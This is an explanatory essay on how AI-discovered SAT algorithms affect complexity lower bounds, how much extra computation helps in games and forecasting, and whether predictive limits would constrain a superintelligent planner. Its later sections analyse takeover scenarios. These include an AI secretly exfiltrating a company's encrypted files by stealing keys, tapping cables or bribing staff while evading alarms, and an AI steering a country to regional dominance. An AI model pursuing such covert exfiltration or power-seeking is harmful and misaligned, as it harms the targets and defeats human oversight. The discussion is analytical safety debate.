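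Better tuning is unlikely to make this approach practical. Majdoddin proved that no algorithm in a class containing Anthropic's can give a speedup on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, counting only the main part of the computation. With K tables, such an algorithm can't bring the exponent per shared bit below 1/log K, so a small enough exponent requires an enormous number of tables. OpenAI's algorithm is outside this class and improves faster, but its constant is so large that even after plausible improvements he expects a crossover near 2^370,000 variables. Neither algorithm helps a planner, though an entirely different method might.

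### Problems that gained nothing

Even in theory, the new algorithms don't speed up every NP-complete problem. Fortnow gives the examples of Subset Sum (deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target) and the travelling salesman problem. The best methods take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for Subset Sum and roughly 2^n steps for the travelling salesman problem with n places.

Any problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT, but the translation may add many variables. A natural formula for a tour of 50 places has a variable for each combination of place and position, which makes 2,500 variables before any are added to track the tour's length. Reducing an exponent of 2,500 by a small fraction doesn't help when a direct method already has an exponent of 50. The new algorithms also leave the power of n in the exponent close to 1. According to Fortnow, a subexponential method for everything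 in NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where that power shrinks towards zero.

### Repairing the lower bounds

Hundreds of published lower bounds were proved assuming ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most still hold in a slightly weaker form if SH is assumed instead. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed SH nine years before ETH appeared, and stated it in terms of a formula's length rather than its number of variables.

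The difference matters because a 3-SAT formula with n variables can have on the order of n³ clauses. Brunner and colleagues split such a formula into many formulas with only slightly more than n clauses each. The original has a solution exactly when at least one of the new formulas does. They keep the number and length of the new formulas small enough that a fast algorithm for short formulas would also solve the original quickly. This proves that SH is equivalent to the assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above 0.

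Tracking how much each translation enlarges the problem then recovers the old lower bounds. For example, one translation turns a 3-SAT formula of size s, counting variables and clauses, into the problem of finding the shortest tour of about s² points on a flat surface, with distances measured in straight lines. If somebody could find the shortest tour of N points in 2^(N^0.49) steps, they could solve the formula in about 2^((s²)^0.49) = 2^(s^0.98) steps, which would contradict SH. ETH ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than √N, whereas SH rules out N^(0.5−ε) for every fixed ε above 0.

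SH can't be used to distinguish exponents that differ only by a logarithmic factor, and sometimes that factor matters. Suppose k² people stand in k rows of k, and the task is to choose one person from each row so that all those chosen know one another. Trying every choice takes k^k steps, and ETH implied that no method could do much better. SH would still allow a method that takes 2^k steps, which for k = 100 is about 10^30 steps instead of 10^200. Szeider has proposed assuming that this problem is as hard as ETH implied, since the new SAT algorithms aren't known to solve it faster in general.

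*Running-Time Lower Bounds* (Molter, 2026) recovers other bounds from an older assumption about finding k mutual acquaintances among n people. The assumption is that no algorithm can do this in time equal to a function of k multiplied by a power of n, such as n³, that is the same for every k. In several cases this restores the old exponent, including its logarithmic factor. The bounds apply only to algorithms for which one can compute how large an input must be before a given saving in running time appears.

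Majdoddin proved that a restricted version of Anthropic's approach, with two balanced rounds of merging, can't refute SH. The other evidence for SH is mostly that nobody has found an algorithm that refutes it, which was also the main evidence for ETH. Brunner and colleagues discuss weaker assumptions to use if SH fails, such as that SAT takes at least 2^(L^β) steps for some smaller fixed power β.

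### What happens to the equilibrium results

Some bounds on predicting rational opponents assumed ETH or a related hypothesis. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2014), in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium*, studied approximate equilibria in which the players' total payoff is close to the best possible. They proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one would solve SAT in 2^(√n) steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

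SH rules this out too, since √n is n^0.5. For a million variables, 2^(√n) is 2^1,000, whereas the new algorithms would take close to 2^1,000,000 steps, even ignoring their constants. Anyone who accepts SH should therefore still expect no polynomial-time method to find these equilibria.

The exact lower bound becomes slightly weaker. The translation turns a SAT problem of size n into a game of size N, where log N is about √n. An algorithm that solved the game in N^((log N)^0.9) = 2^((log N)^1.9) steps would therefore solve SAT in about 2^(n^0.95) steps, which contradicts SH. The same calculation works for any fixed power below 1 in place of 0.9. The best known method takes about N^(log N) steps, so little room for improvement remains.

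Finding any approximate equilibrium, whatever its total payoff, might be easier. Rubinstein's lower bound for that task assumes ETH for PPAD, which concerns END-OF-LINE, the problem of following a path to its end. The assumption has a strict form and a looser one. Let n be the combined length of the two programs that describe the path.

In the strict form, finding an end takes 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above 0. The refutation of ETH also undermines this form. A 3-SAT formula about as long as the programs can express the condition that a point is an end of a path, so the new algorithms can find an end in 2^(o(n)) steps.

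The looser form allows the exponent to be smaller than n by logarithmic factors. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, point out that this was the original version and that the new algorithms don't directly contradict it, because they reduce the exponent by no more than those factors. The looser form is still a riskier assumption than SH. An algorithm that refuted SH would also refute the looser form, through the same translation into 3-SAT, but END-OF-LINE could turn out to be easy even if SH is true.

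Deng and colleagues use the looser form to extend Rubinstein's result to much cruder approximations. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the game has enough players, it takes more than polynomial time to find even an approximate equilibrium in which players could gain up to 0.99 by switching strategies. They also note that OpenAI has proved a separate conjecture, PCP for PPAD, which Golowich had to assume to get a sharper bound on two-player games.

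### New proofs of hardness

AI models have also proved that some problems are hard. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists a proof of the unique games conjecture, with a Lean version, among the results that OpenAI released on October 6. The conjecture implies that many approximate answers are as hard to find as exact ones.

Suppose an auditor wants to interview as few employees as possible while including at least one party to every suspicious payment. A simple method is to pick a payment that the list doesn't yet cover, add both parties, and repeat. The resulting list is at most twice as long as the shortest possible one. Subhash Khot and Oded Regev had shown that, if the conjecture was true and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method could guarantee a factor substantially below 2. Their result now depends only on P ≠ NP.

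In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 by 20 matrix, each formula combines about 2.4 × 10^18 products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that needs only a few thousand operations. The new theorem shows that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent in polynomially many steps. This doesn't settle P versus NP, since ordinary programs can also compare numbers and work on their individual digits.

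Earlier that month, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits what quantum computers can gain on unstructured data. On most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Shor's factoring algorithm is consistent with this because it looks for the period of a repeating sequence, and a random sequence almost never repeats. The theorem needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only reads of the data, not the computation between them.

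### How close is a proof that P ≠ NP?

Fortnow wrote on October 7 that none of OpenAI's new results brought a solution to P versus NP any closer. By November 25, after the VP ≠ VNP result, Scott Aaronson had written on his blog that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. In December, Fortnow still saw no good approach and repeated an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". Both believe P ≠ NP and disagree only about how soon anyone will prove it. Fortnow's forecast looks less safe than it would have a year earlier, given how many old problems AI models solved in 2026, but those solutions don't provide the missing approach to P versus NP.

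The informal case for P ≠ NP is also better than the one for ETH was. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old draft that gives two main reasons to believe P ≠ NP: many people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for SAT, and such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy. The draft gives the second reason more weight. That reason never applied as strongly to ETH, because a slightly faster method for 3-SAT need not help with the travelling salesman problem, and the new one doesn't. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would leave SH open.

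## How much does extra computation buy on a hard problem?

When the computation needed to solve a problem grows exponentially with the problem's size, even an enormous increase in computing power makes only slightly larger versions solvable. In a contest, though, an answer slightly better than the opponent's may be enough to win.

### Why the gains are logarithmic

Suppose a method takes b^n steps on a problem of size n, and a planner can afford B steps. The largest problem it can solve has b^n = B, so

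n = log B/log b.

If solving a problem of size n takes b^n steps, multiplying the available computation by k adds log k/log b to the largest n that can be solved, however much computation was available before. For b = 2, a 10^30-fold increase adds 30/log₁₀ 2, or about 100. Replacing one computer with a trillion computers, each a billion billion times as fast, would provide that increase, and a planner that could handle 60 variables could then handle 160.

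The same formula applies to lookahead in games. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn, so a plain search that looks d moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, examines about 35^d positions. A millionfold increase in computing adds about 3.9 moves of lookahead (6/log₁₀ 35 = 6/1.544).

Chess programs can skip most of these positions by using a technique called alpha–beta pruning. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now considering a second one. If it finds a reply that wins the opponent a rook, it can reject the second move without looking at the other 34 replies. In the ideal case, where the program always examines the best moves first, the number of positions it must examine falls to about 35^(d/2). Looking four moves ahead then takes about 2,450 positions instead of 1.5 million, and a millionfold increase in computing adds about 7.8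 moves instead of 3.9.

### What a deeper search is worth

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which turn a difference in rating into an expected score. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives 1/(1 + 0.562), or 64%. If there are no draws, a player who wins 64% of games has about a 93% chance of winning most of a 25-game match, and a 99.8% chance over 101 games. A modest advantage therefore becomes nearly decisive if the contest repeats often enough. In a contest that happens only once, it remains 64%.

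Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured the value of lookahead in the early 1980s with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. He had versions of Belle play 20-game matches against versions that searched one move less deeply. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that each extra move of depth added an average of 246 rating points in the first experiment and 217 in the second. If each extra move multiplies the work by about 5.5, the gain is roughly 90 to 100 points per doubling of computing power.

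Twenty games are too few to reveal a gradual decline, so Heinz ran 14,650 games between versions of Fritz 6, a leading commercial chess program. Looking seven moves ahead instead of six added 169 rating points, but looking twelve ahead instead of eleven added only 84. The deeper version lost about 11% of its games throughout, while the share of draws rose from about 30% to 52%.

Diminishing returns can still add up to a large advantage. Looking twelve moves ahead instead of five adds a total of 880 points, which corresponds to an expected score above 99%. With ideal pruning, a millionfold increase in computing adds slightly more than those seven extra moves.

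Recent programs show the same decline. In *time odds matches*, the program Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained 55 points when its thinking time doubled from one second to two, but only 34 when it doubled from eight to sixteen. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small neural network for two and a half days and tested it with different amounts of search:

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the previous row |
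|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The two largest searches explored several lines in parallel, which made them slightly less useful, so the decline may be a little smaller than the table shows.

### Trading practice for search

A planner can also spend computation on training before the game starts. Jones (2021) studied this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* with Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9.

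In the board game Hex, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, until play became perfect. A program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. Jones compares this to a contest in which players draw one random number for each unit of computation they have, and the highest number wins. A player with 20 draws against an opponent's 10 has the highest of the 30 numbers two-thirds of the time. A tenfold advantage in that contest gives odds of 10 to 1, or 400 points, compared with about 500 in Hex. The match is therefore only approximate, and Jones accepts that it may be a coincidence.

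Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. If that continued, perfect play on a 19 by 19 board, the size used in Go, would take about 280 million (7^10) times as much computation as on a 9 by 9 board.

On the 9 by 9 board, ten times as much training let a program play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites later results for Connect Four and Pentago in which ratings also rise with the logarithm of computation. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) studies the similar choice between training a language model more and letting it make more attempts at each question.

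### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

The pattern extends beyond games. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared performance with computing power in five fields. In all five, performance improved steadily as computing power grew exponentially.

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase in computing | Variation in performance explained |
|---|---|---|
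| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

Weather forecasting needs rapidly growing computing power because halving the distance between grid points in all three dimensions gives eight times as many points. The US weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The error in its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

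These figures probably overstate the effect of computing, because algorithms improved over the same years. The protein result rests on five data points, one of which is AlphaFold 2, a new method as well as a larger computation. The oil result covers one company, BP, and adjusts for wells getting harder to find. With the same computing, BP's success rate fell by 14 points a year, so it needed ten times as much computing every three years to keep the rate level.

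Some of these trends can't continue for long. AlphaFold 2 scored about 92 out of 100 in 2020, which leaves room for little more than one more tenfold increase in computation at the old rate of improvement. The oil company Eni's HPC6 supercomputer, which started up in 2024, has a peak speed about 30 times that of the Eni machine Thompson and colleagues describe. At BP's rate, a 30-fold increase would add about 65 percentage points to a drilling success rate, but the US average was already around 70% in the 2010s.

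In other fields, new methods have changed the trend. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began issuing regular forecasts with AIFS, a neural network. AIFS beats the Centre's physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20%, and uses about a thousand times less energy per forecast, but it still depends on decades of weather records that scientists reconstructed with physics-based models. In Go, the program KataGo needed about 50 times less training computation than comparable earlier programs, and volunteers were still training stronger networks for it in 2025.

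### Changing the base of the exponential

In the formula n = log B/log b, multiplying the budget B by a given factor adds a fixed amount to n, while a better algorithm that lowers b multiplies n. With a budget of 10^18 steps, a method that takes 2^n steps can solve a problem of size 60, and one that takes 1.1^n steps can solve a problem of size 435. This gain is much larger than the gain from the 10^30-fold increase in computing.

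Learned judgement can lower the base too. If a chess player can tell at a glance that only three of the 35 moves deserve attention, a millionfold increase in computing adds 12.6 moves of lookahead instead of 3.9, even without pruning. But the best move may be one of the 32 that the player ignored.

Stockfish, the leading open-source chess program, has improved in this way. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the project, shows that version 10 had to search 338 times as many positions as version 17 to reach a nominal depth of 49 from the opening position. The corresponding bases are about 1.68 for version 10 and 1.49 for version 17. The depth is nominal because the program cuts unpromising lines short, so equal depths don't guarantee equal quality.

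Matches give a fairer comparison. Stockfish 14, from 2021, needs about six times as much time as Stockfish 17, from 2024, to play equally well in fast games, and about 16 times as much in slower ones. The project reports gains of up to 46 points for Stockfish 18 and up to 44 more for Stockfish 19, both released in 2026. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern program running on a 1994 home computer could have matched Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat him, examined 200 million positions a second.

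In AI more broadly, algorithms have also improved faster than hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives estimated yearly gains of about 1.3 times in computing per dollar and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency, meaning performance per unit of computation. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a newer estimate for algorithms of about 6 times a year. At these rates, a tenfold gain takes nearly nine years from hardware prices, but only about two years from algorithms improving 3 times a year, or 15 months at 6 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests 16 to 60 times a year, but for the narrower task of matching performance that other models have already reached.

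The computation used to train the largest AI models has also grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Computing per dollar improves much more slowly, so most of that growth must come from higher spending.

How much a better algorithm helps can depend on how much computation is available. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an estimated 22,000-fold gain from algorithms over ten years with a 32-fold gain from hardware, but finds that the algorithmic gain could be only 20-fold for small training runs. The largest part of the algorithmic gain came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation.

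Computing and algorithms are hard to separate because researchers need computing to test new ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) therefore treats algorithmic progress as partly a result of investment in computing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), similarly calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, though he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities.

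### Where more computation barely helps

A player can't improve on perfect play, which is why the ratings in Jones's Hex experiments eventually stopped rising.

Chess programs may be getting close to this ceiling. Suppose that chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, and that a program draws 90% of its games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest. The perfect player's expected score is then 55%, a lead of only 35 rating points. More computation could increase that lead only by finding moves that make this particular opponent more likely to make a mistake.

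Stockfish's own tests show a similar pattern. In *Useful data*, versions 17 and 14 play each balanced opening twice, swapping colours. With a minute each per game, plus a small allowance per move, 62% of these pairs end level, and version 14 wins fewer than one in 200. When version 14 gets eight times as much time, 92% end level, and it wins about 2%. With the extra time, version 14 avoids many defeats but still rarely wins. Testers often use unbalanced openings instead, so that differences in strength show up in the results.

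More search can even make a program weaker if the search is solving the wrong problem. A chess program that starts without its queen needs its opponent to make mistakes, but a standard search looks for the best moves against strong replies. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that the Leela chess program played such games best when it searched about 800 positions per move, and got worse when it searched more. A different search method raised its win rate from 35% to 58% with the same number of positions.

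More reasoning can also make language models less accurate. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two older reasoning models on 60 competition mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per problem and then fell. The problems have exact answers, so the drop is a weakness of those models rather than a limit on how accurately the problems can be solved.

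Chance limits prediction, whatever the method. An atom of iodine-131 has a 50% chance of decaying within about eight days, and according to standard quantum mechanics, nothing about its present state determines when it will decay. A planner can work out that probability on a pocket calculator, and a bigger computer won't improve the forecast. Computing can still help a planner find gambles with slightly better odds, but as with a small lead in rating, the benefit is reliable only over many repetitions.

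## Do these limits constrain a superintelligent planner?

Some writers argue that limits on prediction would stop even a superintelligent AI from gaining overwhelming power. Their arguments differ in detail, but most follow this outline:

1. To gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, a planner must predict the world far ahead.
2. The parts of the world that matter are irreducible, chaotic or intractable, so nobody can predict them far ahead.
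3. Greater intelligence doesn't remove these limits.
4. A superintelligent planner's advantage therefore has a limit, and perhaps a low one.

Every planner's power has some limit, so the conclusion is reassuring only if the limit is low enough to matter in a conflict with people.

### No mind can jump ahead

Wolfram gives the strongest version of the claim that intelligence can't remove the limits. He writes that a forecaster would have to be "infinitely smarter" than a system to work out what the system will do without following its steps, and his Principle of Computational Equivalence rules this out for any brain or AI. In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2016), he says the Principle makes the idea of superintelligence less plausible, because many things already have roughly equivalent intelligence. A planner could try to deal only with the predictable parts of the world, but Wolfram points out that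 we often can't choose which questions about nature we have to answer.

Pebblebed's 2025 essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* reaches a similar conclusion from complexity theory. It argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because the word has no technical definition, whereas hardness has one that applies to every possible solver. It concludes that an AI would run into hard problems wherever people do, and that engineers could build further barriers out of such problems, as cryptographers already do.

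Both arguments are right that a proved limit applies to everyone. But Wolfram's Principle is about what systems can compute, and systems that can compute the same things can differ enormously in speed. Pebblebed's examples of hard problems are finding the shortest route, satisfying a logical formula and packing the most valuable items into a bag. Programs solve large practical cases of the route and formula problems, and the packing problem becomes easy when the values or weights contain random errors. Encryption is a better example because its designers aim for problems that are hard in typical cases. But nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and Pebblebed acknowledges that P versus NP is still open.

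### What chaos takes away

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider a mind whose intelligence and computing power are limited only by the laws of physics. Such a mind could have little room to improve on people at a task, either because people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because it is too hard for any mind to do well. They argue that chaos makes many predictions too hard. For example, a weather simulation run more than about ten days ahead does worse than a guess based on the place's past weather.

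If a small measurement error δ grows like e^(λt), and the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast lasts for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Making δ a million times smaller therefore adds a fixed amount to T. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) demonstrates this with a rule that squares a number and subtracts 1.9 at every step. The forecast lasts 49 steps with a starting error of one part in ten billion, and 74 steps with an error a million times smaller. Measuring to the Planck length, which the paper treats as the smallest measurable distance, makes the forecast last only about three times as long as the original 49 steps.

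Unlike irreducibility, this is a limit on data, so extra computing power can't overcome it.

Heninger and Johnson accept that forecasters can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system. They say this fails when the statistics themselves change unpredictably, or when the system can settle into one of several lasting patterns depending on exactly how it starts.

Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and they think this probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable. An AI would then find it harder to control a particular person precisely over a long period. They acknowledge that nobody knows how far chaos in neurons affects the behaviour of the whole brain. A manipulator also may not need to control any particular person. If one person in 100 falls for a message, and people respond independently,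 the chance that nobody in a group of 1,000 falls for it is about 0.004%.

### A company with an AI chief executive

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman use chaos to argue against the fear that AI will win by out-planning everyone. They expect AI to surpass people at engineering, hacking and much of science. But they think its advantage shrinks as plans get longer, because even the best forecaster can predict distant events little better than a rule of thumb does. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice that forecasters concentrate on questions of moderate difficulty, where effort makes the most difference.

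They compare two imaginary companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other uses AI for every role, including chief executive. If most of the benefit comes from the engineers and advisers, the second company has little advantage over the first. Similarly, an AI that tried to take over would face people equipped with powerful AI tools, so comparing it with unaided people is misleading.

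Barak and Edelman's evidence includes test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of large companies 0.85 and mayors 0.6. They argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. But the heads of the largest companies scored higher than the heads of the smallest, who were 0.4 above average, so the scores may matter somewhat. The data also don't cover minds far outside the human range.

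Training is another obstacle. Suppose an AI learns only from the final result of a plan, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. Only 0.6% of 100-step attempts would reach the end, so the AI would get few successes to learn from. The head of a company also can't return to an earlier point and try something else, as a chess program can.

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* leaves open whether an AI needs to be better at long-range planning to be dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong copy says the essay assumes one particular route to losing control. The commenter describes an AI that has learned to write excellent code from quick feedback but understands long-term plans no better than people do, and argues that trouble could still develop if such systems took on work throughout the economy.

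### Ways round a hard problem

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen breaks the argument from complexity theory into a chain of claims and disputes each one. The claims are that an AI's tasks are computationally hard, that the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than others can, and that solving those cases brings only slightly greater rewards, with small long-term effects.

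A planner may need to do well only on typical inputs rather than in the worst case, and can often settle for an answer close to the best one. It can also use an algorithm that occasionally makes mistakes, or exploit special features of the problem. For example, sorting n items by comparing them takes about n log n comparisons, but if the items are whole numbers in a small range, a program can sort them in about n steps by counting how often each number occurs.

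A planner can also make a problem easier by changing its environment. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow barcodes on the floor. Branwen cites an idea attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones. For instance, a farmer with a greenhouse has less need for a weather forecast.

Complexity theory usually ignores constant factors too, so two agents can face the same growth in difficulty even if one works a thousand times faster. Branwen adds that a powerful agent can acquire more computers. Extra speed and computers help most with problems whose difficulty grows slowly, because when the work grows exponentially, they only slightly increase the size of the problems an agent can solve.

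His best reply is that small advantages can have large effects. Suppose a shipping company has revenue of $100 million and costs of $97 million. If better planning cuts its costs by 2%, its profit rises from $3 million to almost $5 million. The company can invest the extra money and increase its lead. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* similarly concedes that a machine able to predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading.

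Branwen also compares humans with cats. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and although each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, humans have transformed the planet. Barak and Edelman would give much of the credit to language and shared knowledge. They argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on other people's work. If they are right, the comparison with cats shows less about the value of a bigger brain, but AIs could share knowledge too.

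Some of the writers Branwen answers are mainly concerned with whether an AI could keep improving itself. The technologist Ramez Naam suggested that the effort of designing a mind might grow with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its makers could then design one only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as they are, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. Branwen replies that the AI could copy itself and get 100%. Even without further improvement, a vast number of human-level AIs could have enormous effects. Training a human Go champion takes at least 15 years, whereas someone can just copy AlphaZero to another computer.

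### Does complexity theory say anything practical about AI?

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that these limits don't constrain a superintelligent planner. Hardness theorems are about methods that must work for every instance, whereas a planner faces particular instances and may find a regularity in them or avoid the problem altogether. A commenter expects some ciphers to resist even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would protect anyone from an AI that could physically take apart the computer holding the key.

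Another commenter objects that the AI would still face a combinatorial explosion, because it would eventually have to find the best answer by trial and error. The reply is that human engineers design computer chips even though trying designs at random would take far too long. This is good evidence that hard search problems needn't stop a designer, though some other technology might require a search with no useful structure.

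The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson doesn't dismiss his subject's relevance so completely. In a passage that Branwen quotes, he says that P versus NP has "tremendous relevance to artificial intelligence", but no bearing on the differences between humans and machines. He writes that robots would only need imperfect methods that were better than our imperfect ones to defeat humanity.

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so Barak and Edelman suggest that people might be able to check an AI's reasoning even if they couldn't have produced it. This doesn't work for every plan. In their example, an AI chess player sacrifices its queen because it has an answer to every reply, and the only full explanation may be an enormous tree of moves.

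Complexity theory therefore has some practical uses. Its results support encryption and may help with oversight, but they are much less useful for estimating how far an AI could surpass people at a given task.

### A limit everybody shares

The same limit can apply to people and AIs even if people are far from reaching it. Nobody has a method for perfect chess, yet programs play far better than any human. Weather forecasting has less room for improvement. Useful forecasts already extend to about ten days, and *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research that puts the ceiling for local forecasts at 15 or 16 days, however intelligent the forecaster is.

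This distinction matters in the debate between Stephen Wolfram and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The two discussed the risk on a podcast, MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024). According to *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a blog post about the discussion, Wolfram said that he had long been used to computers smarter than he is and that he regards the universe as smarter than he is too, which would mean that living alongside superior computation is nothing new.

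Yudkowsky was concerned more specifically with an AI that steers the world towards a goal. According to *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener's account, Wolfram kept asking what words like "wanting" and "bad" mean. He also suggested that an AI might understand physics in a way completely alien to us. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether people would survive, as judged from their own point of view. A commenter remembers him comparing the conversation to warning someone about a forest fire and being asked to define fire.

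The same commenter thinks Yudkowsky's argument may not depend on whether irreducibility limits AI. This is right as long as the AI only has to outdo people. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* had made a related point years earlier, describing an observer who expects Kasparov to win without knowing his moves. Kasparov didn't need to foresee the whole game either, as long as he chose better moves than his opponent.

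Wolfram also gave a separate reply about an AI's goals rather than its foresight. By the listener's account, he compared the range of possible goals to the range of mollusc shells, each suited to some place in the environment, and did not share Yudkowsky's intuition that most goals become deadly when a very capable AI pursues them. If Wolfram is right, people might be safe even from an AI with excellent foresight. Otherwise, irreducibility wouldn't protect them from one that planned only slightly better than they did.

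### Breaking into a network

Suppose an AI wants to secretly copy files that a company has encrypted with a strong random key. The AI probably can't find the key by calculation, but attackers often don't need to. Branwen lists methods that the US National Security Agency has used, such as tampering with computers in the post, tapping the cables between data centres and stealing keys. He concludes that the difficulty of factoring large numbers is often among the least important influences on a system's security.

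Undecidability doesn't protect the company much either. No algorithm can find every flaw in every program, but the attacker needs only one usable flaw, and can practise on its own copy of the software. The defender has the harder task of removing all the flaws. Barak and Edelman hope that AI tools will help people write far more software that is mathematically proven to be secure. Such proofs would prevent many attacks, but not those that rely on bribing an employee.

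The most serious limit here is hidden information. The AI may not know which alarms the company has installed or whether an administrator is watching. Suppose the operation takes 20 steps, and each independently has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. The whole operation has a 12% chance of going unnoticed. With a 99% chance per step, the overall chance rises to 82%. If the defender's own AI reduces the chance per step to 95%, the overall chance falls to 36%. Success therefore depends heavily on small improvements at each step and very little on predicting the distant future.

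### A ten-year plan for a region

Suppose a government asks an AI to make its country the leading power in the region within ten years. If each quarter could bring one of three important developments, there would be 3^40, or about 10^19, possible histories. The AI couldn't prepare a separate response to each one.

Faster computers wouldn't remove the main difficulties. A drought or a close election may depend on details too small to measure. Rivals can keep their intentions secret, and they change their behaviour when they guess what the government is planning. These limits make a plan unreliable if it requires a particular candidate to win a close election in year seven, however intelligent the planner.

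A superintelligent planner can act without a detailed ten-year forecast. It can choose what to do this quarter, see what happens and revise the plan. Some facts about the distant future are also fairly easy to predict. The number of 30-year-olds ten years from now, for example, depends mostly on how many 20-year-olds there are today. Money, allies and good information are useful in most possible futures, so the planner can acquire them without knowing which future will come.

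Suppose two countries start with equal resources, and better decisions make one country's resources grow 2% more per quarter. After 40 quarters, that country has about 2.2 times as much as the other. Its long-term advantage comes from repeated short-term skill, which Barak and Edelman agree AI could have.

Their comparison of the two companies is a better objection here than chaos. If the rival country has equally good AI tools, it can match the 2%, and neither gets ahead. Other countries can also copy the leader's methods or form an alliance against it. But this protection would fail if one planner's AI tools were much better than everyone else's, even though chaos would limit them all equally.

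### Can people predict the AI?

Anyone who expects computational irreducibility to limit an AI's foresight should also expect it to limit people's ability to predict the AI. If there is no shortcut to the result of a complicated computation, an AI's designers can't always work out what it will do without running it.

Alignment is the effort to make AIs do what people want. In an exchange reproduced in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, the interviewer Joe Walker suggests that irreducibility makes it impossible to define alignment mathematically. Wolfram agrees, but the reason he gives is that people don't have a clear statement of what they want. They might ask for AIs that behave like people, but people can behave badly. Irreducibility is a further problem because, even with a perfect definition, there might be no quick way to check whether a given AI would always satisfy it.

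An AI can't copy the world and run it forward, but its developers can copy the AI and watch what it does in tests. Irreducibility doesn't prevent such tests, because they run every step of the AI's computation. However, the AI's later behaviour also depends on what it encounters, and developers can test only a small share of the situations it might face.

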